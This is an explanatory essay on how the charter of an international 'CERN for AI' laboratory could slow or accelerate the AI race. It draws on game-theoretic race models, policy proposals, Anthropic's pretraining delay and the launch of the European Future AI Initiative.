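# Designing the charter of an international AI laboratory to slow the AI race

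## What kind of laboratory is proposed, and what race would it enter?

An international AI laboratory is a research body that the governments of several countries found, pay for and oversee. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed one since 2017, usually under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Many of them hope it would ease the competition to build ever more capable AI systems. It might instead intensify that competition by giving existing competitors a new, well-funded rival to fear. The outcome depends largely on the laboratory's charter, the founding text that sets its purpose, powers, membership and voting rules.

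### Frontier models and the race to build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a huge collection of numbers, called model weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After trillions of such steps, developers train the model further by rewarding useful answers and finished tasks. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

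Training needs compute, or computing power, which is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). One H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, though a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform roughly 10^26 operations in a month. According to the think tank interface, each of the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" is to hold the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s. Many proposed rules for AI set a compute threshold above which a duty applies.

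Chips are only part of the cost. In autumn 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, put the cost of a world-class European developer at €30–35 billion over three years, and frontier AI has advanced a long way since. Money alone is not enough, because a new laboratory also needs data and people who have run very large training runs, most of whom already work for a competitor. interface criticises the European plans for seeming to assume that a shortage of compute is the main reason Europe lags.

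The frontier also advances while a new laboratory is being built. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs €1 billion to train today would cost €100 million in two years and €10 million in four. Matching older models therefore becomes cheap, while staying at the frontier remains expensive. A laboratory that needs three years to open has to plan for a frontier that nobody can yet specify.

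At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. The best models whose weights anyone can download come from China and are some months behind. No intergovernmental laboratory is among the leaders.

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states move faster, and take more risk, because they fear that a rival will get there first. If a developer spends three extra months on safety testing, a competitor may release something better in that time, and a developer that cannot see its competitors' progress has to guess how far behind the delay will leave it. Each competitor may prefer a slower pace for all and still refuse to slow down alone. At Davos in January 2026, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in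 building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). That condition is hard to meet in a race, and his answer to a hypothetical question is not binding and is only weak evidence of what Google would do.

States have their own reasons to race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, describe a contest between the United States and China in which both sides expect AI to become the most important economic and military technology in the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI advances could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. In 2024, a US congressional commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or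 AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). AGI has no agreed definition, but most writers mean a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of domestic AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and they expected the pressure to grow as the technology advanced.

### What a charter fixes

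A charter can be a treaty, a convention or a statute. Governments negotiate it before the laboratory exists, when they have the most freedom to set conditions and know the least about what the laboratory will produce.

CERN is the usual model for such a laboratory. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports what CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, considers the keys to CERN's success. An international treaty gives CERN its legitimacy. Its funding is entirely public, and neither industry nor any single country controls it. Every member country appoints two delegates to the governing body, one scientific and one political. The treaty also binds members to fund the laboratory, so its projects can run for decades, even as governments change.

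This is a good list for a physics laboratory, but it leaves out much of what an AI laboratory would need. No company was racing CERN to discover the next particle, and a particle accelerator can't be copied onto a disk and taken away, as an AI model can. The founders of an AI laboratory could not ignore what members did in their own laboratories, as CERN's founders largely could, so six matters in the charter deserve attention.

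The first is the institution's purpose, defined in the mission clause. A peaceful-purposes clause may also exclude military work. A mission to "advance AI for the benefit of humanity" would permit almost anything, while a mission to "study the safety of models that others have built" would rule out most of what a frontier developer does.

The charter must also settle who can join. Switzerland hosts CERN, yet Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that it may get only limited access to the European Union's "CERN for AI" because it is not an EU member. A charter that admits only allies is easier to agree on but leaves the most feared rival outside. The voting rules then determine who can change the laboratory's course. Giving each country one vote protects small members, but large ones may see no reason to put their best resources under others' control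 unless votes are proportional to the money or chips each member contributes.

Under the articles on resources, members pool money, chips, staff and perhaps existing models, which means placing them under joint ownership or control. Members' duties also cover what they do at home. For example, an exclusivity clause bars them from doing certain work outside the institution.

A member's exit would matter more at an AI laboratory than at CERN, where a departing country leaves the accelerator behind. Unless the charter and the laboratory's security prevent it, a country leaving the AI laboratory could take a copy of the model weights and carry on alone, building on work that all the members had paid for.

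### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly at a 2017 United Nations summit on AI in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Since then, people have used the name for plans that have little in common.

Ho and colleagues made an early attempt to sort such plans, describing four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check that states follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop leading models and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, compute and models for work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

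Ho and colleagues model only the Safety Project on CERN. It would get access to frontier models by agreement with the companies rather than compete to build them. The Collaborative would build frontier models, and for it they draw on different precedents, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the international atomic authority that the United States proposed after the Second World War. Under their classification, many of the plans now named after CERN are plans for a Collaborative.

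Ho and colleagues also matched each function to the problems it could help with. In their table, safety research may help ensure safe development but does not address geopolitical risk. Joint development of frontier models is marked "maybe" for both. It might reduce geopolitical risk because a neutral coalition with strong technology of its own could make falling behind less frightening for everyone else. They call this speculative and give no example of it happening.

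The Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, later catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports this count in a reply that its writer says was drafted with the AI model Claude. By this account, the label covers four things: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure Europe's competitiveness in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

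Proposals for a public counterweight start from a worry about ownership. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, has campaigned since 2018 for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, as its *CERN for AI* sets out. Public AI (2025) presents a more ambitious plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an international public-private laboratory at the frontier, with the aircraft maker Airbus as the precedent. Some supporters of a public counterweight do not want to slow the race. One founder, interviewed by Smith (2023) in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, asked governments to build a giant AI supercomputer because models would "get more powerful anyway".

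Brussels uses the same name for industrial policy. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues want the European Union to pool its resources and talent to develop "world-class, trustworthy AI models", and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has said that Europe wants to repeat CERN's success in AI. Science|Business objects that the Commission's projects borrow the name without the treaty, independence or secure funding that made CERN work. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which counts the Frontier AI Initiative as part of the same European push, argues that a new European developer would stay two or three generations behind the leaders unless they paused. That figure is the writer's own judgement, but the costs and the moving frontier described above also suggest that a new developer would struggle to catch up.

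The "CERN for AI safety" that Marcus supports in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* is closer to a safety research centre. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, suggests that such a body could broker access to the leading models for researchers, who could then compare the safety, bias and robustness of different companies' systems. Its weakness is its dependence on those companies. Ho and colleagues expected access to be hard to negotiate, because a researcher who can examine a model closely may also be able to copy it. They added that the centre might draw safety researchers away from where developers build the systems.

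Finally, the name can mean one joint project to build frontier models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project, but admits that the idea still lacks a detailed plan. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a facility that would centralise the training of frontier models, alongside an agency that monitors compute everywhere else. The Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in *We can prevent AI disaster* would be the only place in the world allowed to do high-risk AI research. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back one laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses instead on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and requires only that several governments sponsor the project and "meaningfully" oversee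 it.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* claims that "almost nobody" explicitly argues for merging the leading developers. That is too strong a claim about writers on the subject, as Brundage shows, but it is fairer to say of governments, which have so far mostly funded the European version.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, may be the most careful treatment of how such a laboratory would operate. It compares an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", and its operating precedent is the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, a sealed facility in which scientists handle the most dangerous viruses. Unlike CERN, which exists to publish its findings, a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory is designed to let work go on without anything getting out. Much of the paper therefore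 covers how to prevent leaks and what the laboratory should do if it discovers a threat to global security.

An earlier CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposes the wider rules within which the laboratory would operate, sorting AI into tiers by risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. States would permit very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

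### Joined, added or neither

These plans propose three kinds of laboratory that would affect the race differently: one that merges existing competitors, one that is added to them, and one that does not build frontier models. Suppose that five developers compete at the frontier. A treaty that merges all five into one laboratory leaves a single project. If it merges only three, three competitors remain: the merged laboratory and the two developers that stayed out. Adding a new laboratory to the five makes six competitors, and if its founders set it up to close the gap with the leaders, it is a catch-up laboratory. A safety centre that trains no frontier models leaves the number at five.

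A laboratory's name does not determine which kind it is. Airbus united European aircraft makers and so gave Boeing a much stronger rival. A European AI laboratory could likewise unite a dozen national efforts and still look like another competitor to people in California or Beijing. A safety centre can also become a different kind of laboratory. If the companies refuse it access to their models, its researchers will have a good argument for training large models of their own to study.

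The joint laboratory in the CIGI papers replaces competitors in very high-risk development only because a single article has states forbid that work everywhere else. Without that article, the same laboratory would be a sixth developer.

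## When does a new laboratory speed up a race, and when does it slow one down?

The number of competitors in a race often matters less than the distance between them. A sixth developer that trails the other five by years gives them little reason to change what they do, but one that arrives just behind the leader may push the leader to cut its safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, shows why with a small mathematical model. It appeared in 2013 as a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*.

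### The race as a game

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

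A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap D. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the second team might then win by taking fewer. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to go slightly below s − D to overtake it. Winning in this way is worth about s − D to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. The second team therefore overtakes if

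s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's best choice is s = D/e, the highest level of safety at which the second team gains nothing by undercutting it. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − D/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues also give for this case. This is the risk at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

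With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake.

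A new laboratory can change these numbers in several ways:

| Situation | Gap D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A new laboratory lands halfway between the first two teams | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The first two teams merge, and the next team is 0.4 behind | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
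| A new laboratory enters far behind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The merger helps because it removes the leader's closest rival. A merger that leaves the leader out can increase the risk. If the second and third teams merged and closed half the gap, the risk would rise to 80 per cent, the same as if a new competitor had arrived.

The formula is also discouraging for a catch-up laboratory, because it suggests that such a laboratory is most dangerous when it almost succeeds. While the laboratory trails the second team, it does not affect the risk. Once it passes that team, the risk starts to climb, reaching 100 per cent when the laboratory draws level with the leader. The risk falls again if the laboratory takes the lead, but returns to the original 60 per cent only when the laboratory is 0.2 ahead. The model compares fixed positions and does not follow a race through time, so this is not a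 forecast.

Halving enmity does as much good as this merger, without anyone changing places. The derivation uses only the runner-up's enmity towards the leader, which reflects how badly the runner-up expects to fare if it loses. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. An international laboratory that admitted the runner-up could therefore both widen the gap and reduce enmity, while one that excluded the runner-up might increase its enmity.

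### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Since safety runs from 0 to 1, µ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At µ = 5, capability matters five times as much. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these average risks:

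| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When every team's capability is public, adding teams always increases the average risk. The leader takes more risks if another team is close behind, and more teams make that more likely. With two teams, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range of possible capability. With five, it is a sixth.

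Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Such a team cuts corners only if it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still consider dividing teams useful only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

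Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own, because a team that cannot tell who is close behind has less reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on µ, as the table shows. This is a problem for a laboratory that hopes to calm a race through openness, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. Developers in 2026 release models that anyone can compare, so their situation is closer to knowing everyone's capability than to complete ignorance, even if their unreleased models keep some capabilities hidden.

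### What the model leaves out

The model gives the chance that the first very powerful AI causes a disaster, but not when that AI will arrive. If every team's capability grew by the same amount, the gaps between teams and the model's risk estimate would stay the same, although in reality everyone would have less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to learn from it.

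The model also fixes capabilities and enmity, with the same enmity between every pair of teams, so a newcomer can't teach its competitors anything, take their staff or frighten them. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying enmity between teams as a possible refinement, but they leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Such a preference is conceivable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the enemy as worse than risking nuclear war.

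A government that hears of a large new AI project has to guess what its founders intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its rivals may conclude that they must race too or face domination, or that mutual restraint is no longer possible. A state that was not racing may then start because it fears that others are. In 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download the weights of many frontier models. Rendall and colleagues still saw little sign in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd for a government in a race.

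It is hard to deny that AI companies are racing, and the head of Anthropic describes his own industry that way. Alarm may therefore do the most harm between states, where there is still a race to prevent. Since governments would found an international laboratory, other governments are most likely to see it as a challenge.

The history of Anthropic suggests that a safety mission does not remove this danger. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he and his colleagues founded the company to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a careful developer's practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the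 field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, which is not a worthwhile trade if the "top" is still not safe enough.

Amodei has a stake in the question and his evidence is anecdotal, but his concession is more credible because it goes against his interest. A public laboratory that tried to lead by example would face the same tension. It might set a useful example without being the leader, since Amodei thinks a company that is behind can still influence others this way, though less strongly.

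Many scientists would expect an AI laboratory named after CERN to publish its results, as CERN does. Published or stolen methods help followers more than leaders, who often know them already. In the worked example, a paper that raised the second team's capability by 0.1 and taught the leader nothing would increase the risk from 60 to 80 per cent, as the new entrant did.

Theft could have the same result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They write that AI companies are generally believed to have reached level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival may not need to steal the weights, because it can pay for ordinary access to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. William MacAskill acknowledges in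 his proposal for Forethought that having many member states makes secrets harder to keep.

Some methods are worth sharing, however. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so every state has a reason to share ways of making AI pursue the goals that people intend, which is known as the alignment problem. They recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product, while a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful. A laboratory would therefore need someone to judge which results to publish.

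MacAskill wants an international project to do training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He suggests that governments could promise in advance to buy very large numbers of chips, which would reduce uncertainty for Nvidia and for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. He also hopes to persuade TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to expand production.

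A new laboratory could slow its competitors in its early years and speed them up later. While chip factories are running at capacity, every chip the laboratory buys is one that a competitor cannot have, so a large public order may slow the competition. If the order leads manufacturers to open new factories, it will later increase the supply for everyone. Hiring works similarly. The laboratory first takes experienced people from the companies, but it also trains newcomers, some of whom will later leave for the companies. These predictions come from ordinary economic reasoning rather than measurement.

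A large public laboratory could speed up the race by bringing more money into it. It could lead other governments to fund competitors. It might also finance the existing developers directly, because MacAskill proposes contracting the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The sums could be enormous, since he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

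MacAskill admits that the larger training runs he proposes "would accelerate AI development". He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for its developers having more control, including the ability to stop and start. Whether that is a good trade depends on how valuable a lead is.

### Would a large lead bring safety?

MacAskill argues that a project with no close competitor can afford to wait. He expects the most dangerous period to be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and he thinks that "even the ability to pause for a few months at a time" during it could be hugely valuable. A dominant project would also face less pressure to develop dangerous military applications, could advance less dangerous uses first, and could protect its model weights more easily. His proposed project would get its lead partly from larger training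 runs and partly from members' promise to stop frontier training elsewhere. MacAskill calls this view tentative, and he worries that an international bureaucracy could fall behind its competitors or make poor decisions.

The race model supports the first step of this argument, because in the model a leader can choose complete safety if its lead is as large as its rivals' enmity. But the model takes the lead as given, and most of the criticism is about how a project would get a large lead, keep it and use it.

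*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, which is the usual reason for racing to build one. It then considers how a rival state would respond. If the rival can spy on the project, it may keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with the help of secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the lead disappears. If spying fails, the rival faces a threat to its survival and may attack the data centres before the project is complete.

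They see three ways out of this dilemma. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but this is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Or the rival might refrain from attacking because it thinks it has a good chance of winning. That would require a very close race, which would leave the leader no spare time to work on safety.

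The argument is strongest against a single country racing for military dominance. It is weaker against a project that includes the rival, or one whose technology brings only a gradual advantage. MacAskill's project falls in between. He would encourage China to join, but not as a founding member. He admits that his version is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations would be, and that this "could lead to racing or conflict".

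Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead for the lead to matter. A small advantage may not be decisive, and a large one is hard to build if each further step at the frontier takes more resources while followers can catch up through theft and distillation. A state falling behind could also sabotage the leader. They acknowledge that AI might help companies defend themselves and that an intelligence explosion could quickly produce a large gap. But developers would then be more likely to lose control of their systems, in which case no human would hold the lead.

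A country with a real lead may not use it for safety. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that Washington would want to use its lead this way and that China would neither attack beforehand nor refuse the settlement afterwards. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. This last danger is smaller in a coalition, because each government has a reason to insist on checks against the others.

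Both sides have a point, and the race model can reconcile them. Suppose that a well-funded laboratory doubles the leader's gap from 0.2 to 0.4, and its rivals become so alarmed that their enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1. The leader still chooses safety 0.4, and the risk is still 60 per cent. If the money also sped up development, everyone has less time. If the laboratory had instead created the same gap by merging with the runner-up, there would be no reason to expect such alarm from the former runner-up, and no extra training would be needed. Other states might still object to the merger, as China surely would if two American companies combined their best models.

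Much also depends on what each state expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that thinks only of its own survival will then go ahead and build it. Lowering the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, but a laboratory that convinced Beijing that it had to race would raise that figure.

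According to one analysis, states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

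Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. After allowing for the dangers of racing and the difficulty of getting ahead, they value mutual restraint at 3 for each state and a mutual race at 1. A state that races alone also gets 3, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, if a state's choice doesn't influence its rival, it still does slightly better by racing whenever it has any doubt that the rival will hold back. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that one state's restraint encourages the other's. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of holding back when the state does, but only a 30 per cent chance when the state races, restraint is worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.6.

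The payoffs are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only their order. But the difference between the two games helps explain why the same laboratory could have opposite effects. Restraint becomes more attractive to rivals if the founders can persuade them that the laboratory will hold back; otherwise, even a cautious rival has a reason to race.

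### One developer slows down alone

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was a rare case of a leading developer voluntarily slowing part of its work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay. Anthropic delayed the work mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment, and no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

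Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six-week delay, so the next training run will presumably start late but from a better position.

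According to the same group, a different rule would do more than the six-week delay. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that following this rule throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as law, would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

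These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and delay is not the only possible benefit. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it prevented the theft of one model. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway.

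Still, the episode offers some support for MacAskill, because a company near the front chose to spend part of its time on safety without a treaty requiring it. It also shows how little one company can achieve this way. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei thought that with the models of 2026, "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He expected that one company could admit outside evaluators by itself, but thought that pacing the whole industry would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

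Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

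Yet Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A laboratory that merged every American developer would end the race among them, but it would have roughly the same lead over China. Even if it used all of that lead for safety work, it would gain a year at most, which is the lower end of what Amodei hopes for and far less than Lifland thinks necessary.

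## What turns a joint laboratory into a prestige project, and can a mission clause prevent it?

Two days after Anthropic announced its delay, seven European governments launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), to strengthen Europe's position in AI. EFAI is small compared with the leading companies, but its founders want it to be "world-class", and some of the politicians behind it talk about winning the race.

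A joint laboratory becomes a prestige project when its sponsors care more about its size and rank than about what it produces. This is dangerous in a race because a government that has promised voters a leading laboratory will find it hard to let someone else lead, even when slowing down is safer. Founders who want to rule out such ambitions can start with the mission clause.

### The European Future AI Initiative

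Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched EFAI in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an "open, world-class, non-profit AI research lab" that would keep AI talent in Europe, practise open science and help create new technology companies. The founders want it to take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more compute and engineering than a university can offer.

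They also want it to look beyond large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Its research may resemble what is planned for the European Frontier AI initiative, which appears to be EFAI's forerunner. France, Germany and the Commission announced that non-profit laboratory in November 2025. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists four early priorities for it. They are reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards; agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves; physical AI, for robots and other machines; and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

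*Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the Frontier AI initiative was due to launch in late March. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it launched eight months late. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

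EFAI is to begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) a year on public computers for five years. However, Paperjam's *IA* reports from Luxembourg that each state has yet to settle its exact commitment.

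100 million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night for a year. If they were H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is in the range of a single frontier training run. The total would be about a third of that with A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chips, and higher with chips newer than the H100. EFAI could not spend a whole year's compute on one model, because its researchers would need much of it for experiments.

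This is modest compared with the European Union's own plans. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money for seven AI gigafactories and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. One gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply EFAI's yearly allocation in about six weeks.

Private plans are larger still. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, EFAI's compute would be worth €200 million a year. If its first billion in cash has to last five years, the total comes to roughly €400 million a year. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That is $125 billion a year, more than 250 times EFAI's total. Actual spending may fall short of the plan, but even a tenth of it would be more than 25 times EFAI's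 total. On these figures, EFAI will start too far behind the leaders to affect how carefully they work.

EFAI's rules are less clear than its budget. The founders plan to establish it as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU member states can set up with the Commission's approval. An EDIC's statutes describe its tasks, governing bodies and members' votes. EFAI did not yet have statutes in force at its launch, because the approval was still pending. The Commission promised to speed it up. EFAI does have an advisory committee, which according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

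EFAI's members have not yet adopted statutes, so the founders can still write the mission clause well. For now, EFAI has no binding text of its own that determines who could halt a project for safety reasons or whether the laboratory may work for the armed forces. Its commitment to open science makes secret work less likely, but it does not prevent dangerous work, and anyone can use what the laboratory publishes.

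### Why sovereignty raises money

The launch took place at the Tech Creators Summit, where eight large companies presented separate industrial projects. The headline of Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) included the words "win the AI race". French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

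Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, describes one proposal endorsed there, a chip design centre for the robotics, defence, aerospace and car industries. The companies' projects are supposed to add €150 billion a year to European output between 2030 and 2035, although nobody has finalised their funding. None of this is part of EFAI, but foreign governments will probably judge EFAI's purpose by such speeches as well as by its statutes.

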